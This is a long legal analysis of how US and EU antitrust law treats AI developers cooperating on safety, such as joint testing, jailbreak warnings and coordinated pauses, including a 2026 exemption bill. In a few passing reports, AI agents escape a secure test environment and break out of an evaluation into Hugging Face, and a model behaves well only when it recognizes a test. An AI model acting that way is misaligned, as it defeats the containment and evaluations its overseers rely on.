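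A survey could ask subscribers what they would pay to get a better model three months sooner, but their answers would vary a lot. Someone who uses a chatbot to write software all day might pay $30, someone who uses it for recipes might pay nothing, and a third subscriber might prefer the company to take its time. This matters because, to sue as a class, the plaintiffs would have to show that questions common to all subscribers outweigh individual ones.

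The plaintiffs would also have to separate the agreement's effect from other causes of delay. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a class's damages model because it did not isolate the harm attributable to the only theory of liability left in the case. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A subscriber who waited longer for a model because of that pause could not attribute the delay to an agreement with Anthropic.

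The class might also shrink because OpenAI's consumer terms have in recent years required most customers to arbitrate disputes individually, and courts generally enforce such clauses.

### Asking the government for rules

The companies could argue that their statements were lobbying. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors may jointly ask the government for laws or decisions that would hurt competition. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would burden truckers. In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and a union pressed the Labor Secretary for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit such efforts, even when their purpose is to damage a rival.

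The doctrine clearly covers much of what Amodei and Altman said. Amodei asked governments to require every frontier developer to admit evaluators. His November essay also outlines a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which would keep AI systems from taking over the design of their successors. All four companies could campaign for that law together.

This protection does little for the defendants in *Buist*, however, because the plaintiffs object to an alleged agreement to slow down without regulation or an antitrust exemption. They say they have no objection to the companies asking for either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted legislation and got it, but the Court still held that the boycott was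 illegal. Unlike the railroads, which had asked the government to impose a restraint, the lawyers imposed one themselves to pressure the government. Developers that jointly slowed down until Congress acted would be in the same position as the lawyers.

The doctrine also does not necessarily keep a jury from reading Amodei's waiver request, although he was entitled to make it. *Pennington* lets a judge admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to explain other conduct and is not unduly prejudicial.

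### The price of a weak claim

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the four services have 60 million paying subscribers between them, each paying $20 a month, and the agreement lasts a year. The subscribers pay $14.4 billion in that time. If the slowdown took away a share *s* of what they paid for, then

damages before trebling = 60 million × $20 × 12 × *s*

| Share of value lost | Loss | After trebling |
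|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | $72 million | $216 million |
| 2 percent | $288 million | $864 million |
| 10 percent | $1.44 billion | $4.32 billion |

The result depends heavily on *s*, which nobody knows how to measure. If *s* is 2 percent, each subscriber has lost $4.80 over the year, too little to justify an individual lawsuit, but the class as a whole can recover $864 million plus legal fees.

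Suppose the smallest defendant has 5 percent of the subscribers. Its own customers lost $14.4 million, but because liability is joint, it could owe the full trebled damages of $864 million. If the other three defendants settle for a total of $150 million, the court subtracts that amount after trebling, so the smallest defendant could still owe $714 million. It therefore has a strong reason to settle before they do.

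Before any lawsuit, the company's lawyers have to advise it on whether to join a safety project with its rivals. If they put the chance of losing a lawsuit at 3 percent, and the company would have to pay the whole $864 million after a loss, the expected payment is about $26 million. A defense might cost another $20 million, win or lose, for a total of $46 million. If the project would save the company $10 million, joining isn't worth it when a lawsuit is certain. If the chance of a lawsuit is only one in five, the expected cost falls to about $9 million and joining is barely worth it.

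The airline cases suggest that these costs are realistic. In the case about seats, Southwest settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, and neither admitted wrongdoing. In another, passengers sued Delta and AirTran in 2009, accusing them of using calls with investors to coordinate a fee for the first checked bag. The airlines did not win on appeal until 2018.

The arithmetic supports Felstead's worry that antitrust risk deters worthwhile safety projects, particularly for small developers. For the largest companies, $46 million is a minor expense, and they may worry more about handing over internal messages on model releases. Some deterrence is desirable, since Congress tripled damages to discourage cartels. But a lawyer who reads about *Buist* may also advise against a joint test or an exchange of jailbreaks, which don't restrict anyone's output.

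The plaintiffs built their case from public statements, so the easiest precaution for developers is to make fewer of them. The public would then know less about what rival developers say to one another, and a real agreement to hold back products would be harder to detect.

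## Legal clearances and exemptions

A company worried about a suit like *Buist* can seek legal protection before it joins a safety project with its rivals. American law already offers several kinds, which differ in what the company has to file, how long it has to wait and which plaintiffs still pose a risk.

| Route | What the company does | What it gets | Wait | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
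| Business review letter | Describes a planned project to the Justice Department | A statement of current enforcement intentions | Often months | Suits by states and private parties |
| FTC advisory opinion | Describes it to the Federal Trade Commission | Advice from the commissioners or their staff | Often months | The same |
| 2014 cyber statement | Nothing | A general assurance from both agencies | None | The same, and AI dangers that are not cyber threats |
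| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Files a notice within 90 days of signing | Single instead of triple damages | None | Suits for actual losses, and limits on selling products |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Removes personal data, then shares | An exemption for cyber threat information | None while the act is in force | AI dangers that are not cyber threats |
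| Defense Production Act agreement | Joins an agreement that the government starts | A defense in federal and state antitrust suits | Months | Anything outside the agreement |
| Legal duty to stop | Obeys | No agreement for a plaintiff to attack | As long as legislation takes | Anything beyond the duty |

### Asking the enforcers first

Any company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, but only about conduct that has not started. If three developers wanted to test one another's unreleased models, they would send the Antitrust Division a description of the project, the draft contract and whatever else it asked for. The Division can say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it might, or decline to give a view. It then publishes the request and the reply.

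The Division may later change its mind, although it says it has never brought criminal charges over a project that the companies described fully and truthfully. The letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a subscriber could sue over the joint test on the day the letter came out.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions in much the same way. The commissioners answer requests that raise new or important questions, and their staff answer the rest. If the commissioners withdraw an opinion, a company that relied on it in good faith gets a chance to stop before the commissioners act against it. A staff opinion does not bind the commissioners.

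The Just Security article objects that both procedures often take months, which is too slow for a researcher who has just found a flaw in several companies' models. The agencies can work faster. In March 2020, they aimed to answer requests about COVID-19 health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A company also doesn't need a new letter for every warning, because one letter can cover a permanent channel.

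In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for power companies, asked the Department of Justice about a program in which energy companies would exchange cybersecurity practices and warnings about vulnerabilities. The institute promised to keep prices and business plans out of the exchange and not to recommend particular suppliers. The Department replied by letter that it did not intend to challenge the program. In 2014 it sent a similar answer to CyberPoint, a security company that wanted to run a platform called TruSTAR, where members could report attacks anonymously.

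Frontier developers could ask for the same kind of letter for a channel for sharing jailbreaks and signs of attacks. They would list the types of information allowed, name the staff with access and explain how they keep business plans out. A letter is less suited to a coordinated pause, since the Department would want to know which models the pause covers and how long it will last, and developers may not know either until a test fails.

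The FTC and the Justice Department also issued a joint statement on sharing cyber threat information in April 2014, after finding that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing it with competitors. They wrote that they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing, because cyber threat information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or output. This reasoning applies well to sharing a jailbreak, but much less to a company revealing what its unreleased model can do.

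### Guidelines without a replacement

The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in December 2024 had covered all kinds of collaboration between competitors since 2000. They included two safety zones, which excluded per se offences and similarly obvious restraints. The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. Nor would they normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent research efforts had the assets and incentive to compete with it.

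Three developers with 75 percent of assistant sales would have failed the market share test. They might have passed the research test if three other companies had comparable computing power and staff, so the withdrawal may have removed some useful protection for AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman and a prominent critic of an AI exemption, voted against the withdrawal as a commissioner.

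In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. According to Just Security, the research institute RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others submitted comments asking for guidance on AI security. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies had issued nothing on AI security when the Just Security article appeared, after the bill was introduced in July. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

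### Notifying a joint research project

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to any project that fits its definition of a joint venture, whether or not the members have notified anyone. Congress passed the Act in 1984 for joint research and later extended it to joint production and to organizations that develop standards.

Members that also want lower damages must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, identifying themselves and describing the project's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a notice in the Federal Register. After that, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal fees. If a joint safety test had unlawfully cost subscribers $100 million, the developers would owe roughly that amount instead of $300 million. The limit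 also applies to state antitrust claims.

The act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, as well as most limits on members' other research. It therefore would not protect the earlier joint-testing contract's ban on releasing any model until all three had passed, and it probably would not protect the ban on testing with anyone else.

Just Security argues that this route will generally be unavailable because fast-moving AI research often doesn't suit a formal contract. That objection is fair for two researchers who want to talk by phone the same day, but it applies much less to a testing team with a budget and staff, or to a permanent warning channel, which would need a contract anyway. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has filed notices under the act.

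### The exemption for cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further than the agencies' statement of the year before. It exempts companies from federal antitrust law, and from state antitrust law to the extent that state law is consistent with federal law, when they exchange cyber threat indicators or help one another counter cyber threats, provided they do so for a cybersecurity purpose. It also supports a government feed that shares these indicators automatically. According to Just Security, the act may have changed little about what was lawful, but it made the law much clearer.

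This act lets a developer send its competitors the network addresses of hackers who try to steal its model weights (the files that hold what the model has learned). It is less clear whether the act covers distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, and someone who copies a model through a paid account may be doing little more than that. Opening thousands of accounts under false names looks more like an attack. Few company lawyers would want to be the first to test which kinds of distillation the act covers. The act clearly doesn't cover a warning that a model can help make a biological weapon, unless someone has also attacked a computer system.

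The exemption is also temporary. Congress wrote the act to expire at the end of September 2025, let it lapse for several weeks that autumn and then revived it temporarily. It was in force in July 2026, when Senator Adam Schiff's office wrote in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* that current law permits cyber threat sharing. Anyone who relies on the exemption has to check that the latest extension is still in force. If the act lapses, it still protects exchanges companies made before it expired.

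### Agreements and orders from the government

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the government host talks between rivals, as Amodei asked it to do in September. Officials must first find that conditions may directly threaten the national defense. They can then invite companies to work out a voluntary agreement. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve its purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records.

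A company that follows an agreement made under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gets a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, but it has to prove that it stayed within the terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 during the pandemic to coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. It held a public meeting in May 2020 and had an agreement by August.

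That procedure doesn't obviously exclude an agreement to delay dangerous models. But companies can't start the procedure themselves, and officials who distrust their motives are unlikely to start it for them. Officials would probably be more receptive to a plan to block foreign distillation.

A law that orders each developer to stop after a failed test would avoid the antitrust problem, but a state law that leaves the terms to the companies might not. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), California required wine merchants to follow resale prices set by producers, but no state official reviewed those prices. The Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law still applied, because a state can shield private firms from it only by clearly adopting a policy of limiting competition and actively supervising the firms that carry it out. A state could therefore order developers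 to pause for 60 days after failing the state's test. If it instead allowed them to agree on a suitable pause, a state official would need to review their agreement.

### The July 2026 bill

None of these routes protects a quick, private agreement between developers to delay a model, but the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, now before Congress, would. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it as S. 5105 on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsor the House version, H.R. 9914.

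The bill applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", meaning the potential for AI to do at least one of the following:

- be stolen, distilled, developed or used by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
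- substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these consequences
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

This list covers disasters and omits many things that safety teams work on. It would not cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself or one that leaks medical records. It would cover an American startup copying a rival's model only if the copying created a substantial risk of something on the list. The item about monitoring and control is quite broad, though. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could plausibly qualify, since that behavior makes evaluation less reliable.

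Two or more companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its testers. The companies don't have to notify anyone. The protection is open to small developers, nonprofit evaluators and state agencies as well as to the largest companies.

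The protection for sharing doesn't cover price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 cyber act has similar exclusions, but it also excludes exchanges of customer lists and plans for future competition, which the new bill leaves out. Its sponsors may have wanted to let companies name suspicious accounts, which the 2015 wording makes awkward, but the omission could also make it easier to defend an exchange of release dates. The sponsors could restore the ban on sharing competitive plans without hindering the search for copiers.

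**Delays.** Companies may also "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Their only purpose must be to reduce covered risks, and they must first send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait or get approval after sending it. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require a new notice if the companies extend it. Limiting testing could be sensible where the test itself is dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face.

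The bill's list of conduct that stays illegal applies only to the sharing clause. If three developers agreed to cut off every customer they suspected of distillation for China, the sharing clause would not protect them, because that is a boycott. But they could argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI and claim protection under the delay clause, provided they had given notice. Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as prohibiting boycotts unrelated to legitimate security threats, which could allow this one. The bill could state more clearly whether the delay clause covers such a boycott.

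A company that receives information or assistance must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. Otherwise, it loses the exemption. The sender keeps its protection if it acted properly.

**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company must raise it and prove good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Courts can rarely decide such questions from the complaint alone, so plaintiffs might still get to search the company's files. In the previous section's hypothetical example, a lawsuit had an expected cost of about $46 million. If the bill cut the chance of losing from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, that cost would fall to about $24 million, most of it lawyers' fees.

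**Injunctions and secrecy.** The attorney general may ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. If the companies have proved their defense, the government can win only by showing that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Showing that a delay's harm to customers outweighs its benefits is not enough. The government may use the notices only to seek injunctions and must withhold them from the public. Secrecy may lead companies to describe a dangerous model more frankly, but it might also prevent customers from ever learning why three developers all missed their launch dates.

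### The attempt through the defense bill

Latta first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. The version he offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), shares much of its wording with the July bill, but the differences mostly favor the developers.

| | Latta's amendment, June | Stand-alone bill, July |
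|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct before a delay | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies | Coordinating and entering into agreements |
| Who receives notice | Attorney general and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who may seek an injunction | Attorney general or FTC | Attorney general |
| What defeats the exemption | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The companies fail to prove their defense, or the government shows a rise in covered risks |
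| Distillation | Covered as unauthorized extraction | Also named among the foreign threats |
| Infrastructure damage | Includes harm to economic security | Leaves that harm out |
| AI that improves itself | Must create a "reasonable risk" of a listed harm | Must create a "substantial risk" |

The most important change, shown in the first row, is that the July bill expressly protects a signed agreement to slow down. Latta's amendment would have protected developers while they talked about slowing down, but its wording left room to argue that a signed agreement to do so remained illegal. The amendment would also have let enforcers end the exemption by making their own finding, including that the companies were behaving unreasonably, whereas the July bill requires them to persuade a judge.

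Schiff and Banks submitted their own amendment to the Senate's defense bill on July 13 (Congressional Record, 2026). It kept Latta's narrower wording on delays but dropped notice to the FTC. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, as is usual for amendments that a senator may call up later. The express protection for agreements appeared ten days later, in the stand-alone bill.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier that year. That week, because of Amodei's proposal, lawmakers who had seen the clause as a defense against Chinese copying had to consider it as permission for American companies to slow down.

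### One warning and one delay

Suppose developer A discovers a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and A sends the prompt and a suggested fix to developers B and C. The bill would protect this exchange, even if no one notified the government, because the warning concerns a chemical weapon, which is a covered risk, and A is trying to prevent harm.

B is also protected if it gives the prompt only to its safety team, logs who opens it and fixes its own model. If B's sales staff use the warning to tell hospitals that A's product is dangerous, B loses the exemption because it has used the warning for another purpose. A did nothing wrong and keeps its exemption. Losing the exemption does not by itself make B liable, since a plaintiff would still have to prove an antitrust violation under the ordinary rules.

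Now suppose A adds, "We're postponing our launch until September while we fix this." B may need the date of the fix but not the launch date, so a court could conclude that the sentence served a commercial purpose, and A should leave it out. Latta's amendment would give the same results for this exchange, except that either agency could end the protection by finding that the companies had acted unreasonably.

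The delay is harder. Just Security describes an executive order that gives the government a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models, and notes that earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. Suppose A, B and C think 30 days is too short to test whether their next models could run a serious cyberattack, so they agree to wait 90. Each would be afraid to wait the extra 60 days alone.

The companies notify the Antitrust Division in writing, naming offensive cyber weapons as the risk and the 60 days as the restriction. They can begin as soon as they submit the notice. If subscribers sue, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and solely for safety. Huamani reports a case in which others have already sued four developers. Test plans and correspondence with the government would help prove good faith and a safety purpose. An email from B's finance chief, pleased that the delay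 will let B sell the old model through Christmas, would weaken the defense, but might not defeat it if safety staff made the decision.

A delay will nearly always have commercial effects, such as saving computing costs or keeping an older product profitable for longer. The bill's exemption depends on the companies' purpose, so a profitable side effect should not defeat it by itself. Purpose is hard to prove when the same executives are responsible for both safety and revenue. A short delay that ends automatically would be easier to defend than one the companies can keep extending.

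The government could ask a judge to end the delay and show, for example, that a Chinese developer would use the 60 days to release a similar model with no safeguards, which might make a cyberattack more likely overall. It would fail if it showed only that waiting had cost American businesses billions of dollars. Under Latta's version, the FTC could object that the delay was unreasonably anticompetitive, and A, B and C might never have had protection for their agreement.

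### The dispute over whether developers need an exemption

The case for new legislation rests partly on what developers and their staff have said. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have indicated for years that antitrust concerns stand in the way of security cooperation, according to Just Security. In off-the-record meetings, employees often cite their lawyers' caution as a central obstacle. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to allow significant contact between ordinary employees of different companies without guidance or a safe harbor.

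These accounts agree, but nearly all come from people who want the law changed or from companies that would benefit. They also rarely identify a project that a lawyer stopped. The best-documented example is the Frontier Model Forum's refusal even to discuss countering distillation, which its director described to Congress. That caution could do considerable harm. Senator Adam Schiff's office cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which might not stand out.

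Developers already cooperate under current law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange some safety information as members of the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption, and OpenAI said in September that its safety work with rivals needed no waiver. Miller identifies four existing paths, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. But the Forum has no startup members, and startups are least able to pay for a long legal review. The law may therefore be clear enough for a few large companies but still deter others.

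Some of the bill's supporters want it partly because it would make that excuse harder to use. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, accepted that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill would keep that danger to a minimum. Google also supports the bill and hopes to collaborate on standards and benchmarks. Senator Jim Banks's office published statements with the bill, but none of them mentions coordinated delays. Most are about China and threat information, so they show broad support for sharing but are little evidence of whether supporters would back a pause.

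Ferguson objected on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay. If companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He suspected that they wanted barriers to keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

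The Federal Trade Commission chairman praised competition among AI developers in August, pointing to their almost weekly releases, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports. He was more worried about chips, energy and construction. His suspicion of a coordinated pause is consistent with this view, because a pause would stop the releases he took as a sign of health. That suspicion applies less well to warnings about jailbreaks, which can help new companies as much as old ones if the new companies receive them. The bill would let small developers take part but wouldn't require large ones to include them.

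Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration sees the companies' request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's position is consistent with its April promise to help companies fight distillation, because a government can support joint defenses against China while opposing a joint slowdown at home. But the July bill covers both, so officials who want the joint defenses may have to ask Congress to remove the slowdown exemption.

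Writers who campaign against monopolies also distrust the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The bill gives their suspicion some support because it sets no limit on how long a delay may last. Altman's conduct supports it less, since he said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption before starting safety work.

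Most of the antitrust experts on the panel of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, and noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. Another recommended business review letters but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. A third wanted no exemption and thought a standards organization might deal with safety under existing law. Only one expert was open to a formal exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would start a slippery slope.

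Agency guidance could come much sooner than a statute, and it would probably be enough to make many company lawyers comfortable with exchanging jailbreaks or running joint tests, which courts would judge under the rule of reason anyway. It would help far less with agreements to slow AI development. Even if the agencies promised not to sue over a pause, a subscriber still could, and the agencies can't overrule *Professional Engineers*, which left such exemptions to Congress.

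## Competition law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

An antitrust exemption passed by Congress would not protect frontier developers in Europe, where they also sell their models. Each jurisdiction applies its own competition law to agreements that affect its customers, wherever the companies signed them. Hua and Belfield argue that the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, would generally have jurisdiction over an agreement between two American AI companies, because the market is probably global and large developers are likely to have European subsidiaries.

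In the 1980s, American wood pulp producers that sold abroad through an export association tried to rely on a 1918 US statute that exempts such associations from antitrust law. In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that EU law covered their price agreements because they had carried them out by selling in Europe. It saw no conflict with the American statute, which allowed export cartels but did not require them. The July bill would likewise only allow developers to delay a model. If three developers notified the Justice Department and then held a model back worldwide for 60 days, they would have a defense in the United States but not in the EU or the UK. They could limit a release delay to American customers, but a halt in training would affect customers everywhere.

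The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, so a developer with revenue of €40 billion could owe €4 billion even if it made few of its sales in Europe. An agreement that breaks the rules is also void, so a European court would not enforce the penalty clause in an unlawful pause agreement against a developer that broke it. Customers can sue, but only for their actual losses. Hua and Belfield expect competitors to be an important source of complaints, as they were in the Commission's cases against Google and Microsoft. A small developer left out of a joint safety project would have reason to complain.

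### Object, effect and the four conditions

Article 101(1) covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a firm agreement. The last category makes hearing a rival's plans riskier than it is in the United States. If a company hears them at a meeting and stays in the market, European courts presume that it used the information, unless it publicly distanced itself. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that this presumption can apply after a single meeting. A safety researcher who hears a rival's launch date on a call should therefore object and report it to their own company's lawyers.

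Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning that they are so harmful by nature that the Commission doesn't have to prove any effect. Hua and Belfield's examples include price fixing, limits on output and paying a competitor to delay a launch. For other agreements, the Commission has to show a restriction "by effect", by studying what the agreement does or is likely to do in the market. This resembles the American division between the per se rule and the rule of reason. But in Europe companies can try to justify even a restriction by object, although they rarely succeed. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies prove all of the following:

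1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
4. It doesn't let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

There is also a narrower exception, which comes from *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch bar had banned partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The Court of Justice found that the ban restricted competition but did not breach Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. The US Supreme Court had rejected a broadly similar argument from engineers in 1978. In *European Superleague* (2023), the Court of Justice made clear that companies cannot use this reasoning to defend a restriction by object. The *Wouters* reasoning might help an AI standards body, but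 probably not developers that agree to pause.

### A joint test in Europe

In the earlier example, three developers that together have 75 percent of assistant sales test one another's unreleased models to see whether they help with biological weapons. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, exchanging information about future product characteristics that matter to consumers can restrict competition by object. Giving rivals a full report on an unreleased model might qualify, so the joint team should keep giving each full report only to the model's own developer. An EU regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but competing companies can use it only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less.

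If the test did restrict competition, the developers would have to prove a benefit that comes directly from testing together. Hua and Belfield explain that companies usually do this by combining complementary skills. If each team misses 40 of every 100 faults and they all miss the same 40, the joint test adds nothing. A log of which team found which fault would be good evidence of the benefit. Customers would get their share of it through safer models, provided prices did not rise by more than the extra safety was worth to them.

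The rule on indispensable restrictions is stricter than its American equivalent in *Alston* because the developers bear the burden of proof. They must show that no realistic, less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit and explain why they could not have achieved it alone. The contract's promise not to train on test outputs should count as indispensable, but its ban on releasing any model until all three have passed should not. The developers would also have to explain why they did not hire an outside evaluator. They should have little trouble showing that competition remains if each still sets its own prices and release dates.

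### A pause in Europe

A coordinated pause is much more likely to fall within Article 101(1), which gives agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" as an example of what it prohibits. A halt in training limits technical development even if no product leaves the market.

Good motives would not prevent an agreement from being classified as a restriction of competition by object. In 2002 Ireland's ten main beef processors, with about 93 percent of the market, planned to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter because it had far too many plants. Companies that stayed in business would pay the others to leave. The Court of Justice held in *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008) that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the companies only wanted to rescue their industry. They could raise that purpose only under Article 101(3).

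The hardest condition for a pause to meet is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, because "consumers" means the customers in the affected market. In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission accepted that benefits to society can count, but only if those customers largely overlap with the people who benefit or are part of that group. The customers' share of the benefit must also make up for their losses. The Commission gives the example of drivers who buy cleaner fuel and also breathe the cleaner air. By contrast, shoppers in Europe who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton do not benefit from the cleaner land and water where the cotton grows.

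Some invented figures show how much this matters. Let 30 million Europeans subscribe to the three assistants, and let a three-month pause cost each of them €5 a month in lost value. They lose €15 each, or €450 million together. Now suppose the pause lowers by one in a thousand the chance of a disaster that would cost the EU's 450 million people €1 trillion. The expected benefit is €1 billion, more than twice the loss. But if the benefit is spread evenly, each person gets

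€1 billion ÷ 450 million ≈ €2.22

Each subscriber loses €15 and gains €2.22, so the pause fails, even though society comes out ahead. To pass, it would need an expected benefit of €6.75 billion, which is 15 times the subscribers' combined loss. A pause that prevented a €10 trillion disaster with the same probability would pass, because each person's expected gain would be about €22. The outcome depends on an estimate of the danger, and developers would struggle to support one with the "convincing arguments and evidence" that the courts demand.

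The developers would have a better argument on whether coordination is indispensable. The Commission recognized in the guidelines that a sustainability agreement may be necessary if the first company to act would bear costs while its rivals benefited without sharing them. Developers make a similar argument about pausing alone. OpenAI's decision to halt training on its own after the Hugging Face incident weakens that argument somewhat, although an attack by a company's own agents is an unusually strong reason to stop.

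Competition must also survive the pause, which is harder to show as more developers join. If one stays out, customers still have an alternative, but that developer may build the model the others feared. Discussing OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a project close to advanced AI, Hua and Belfield recommend cooperation broad enough to ease the race but narrow enough to preserve real competition. The Commission's guidelines do, however, allow competition to disappear for a limited period if it can resume unharmed afterwards. A 60-day pause fits that allowance better than one with no end date.

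### Diesel exhaust, washing machines and chickens

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen (with its Audi and Porsche brands) about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for an agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All the companies had technology that injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014 they used technical meetings to agree on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, so each could be confident that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required.

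The carmakers' agreement to limit technical development restricted competition by object, although it did not fix prices or divide customers. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because this was the first cartel it had punished solely for limiting technical development. It also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation raised no concerns, including a standard filler neck and joint work on dosing software. American enforcers had made a similar distinction between joint research and joint delay in the smog case that began in 1969.

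Competition would have brought cleaner air even to people who never bought a diesel car, so in this case protecting competition also served the interests of outsiders. Developers that agreed to do no more safety testing than the law requires would be making the same mistake as the carmakers. The decision does not settle how the law treats an agreement that benefits outsiders but harms customers.

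The Commission had faced that question in 1999, when makers of washing machines with more than 95 percent of European sales agreed to stop producing the least efficient ones. The agreement reduced choice and was likely to raise some prices, but the Commission exempted it because buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times the extra cost. This *CECED* decision is probably the most helpful precedent for a minimum AI safety standard. However, the washing machine buyers gained even without the environmental benefit, and it would be much harder to show that a safety standard benefits people who use a chatbot to write emails.

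The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, reached the opposite result in 2015. Supermarkets, farmers and meat processors had agreed on a standard called the "Chicken of Tomorrow", under which chickens would grow more slowly and have a little more space. By 2020 the supermarkets would stop selling chicken that didn't meet the standard. The ACM surveyed consumers to find out how much they valued the improvements.

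| Per kilo of chicken fillet | Amount |
|---|---|
| What consumers would pay for better animal welfare | €0.68 |
| What they would pay for the environmental measures | €0.14 |
| Total | €0.82 |
| Extra cost of the Chicken of Tomorrow | €1.46 |

Consumers would have lost 64 cents a kilo on average, so the ACM concluded that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption. It counted the chickens' welfare only to the extent that shoppers were willing to pay for it. A regulator using this method for AI would count the safety of non-subscribers only to the extent that subscribers care about them. Subscribers might care a lot, especially about a disaster that could reach their own families, but this would be hard to measure because people answer survey questions about tiny risks of enormous harm inconsistently.

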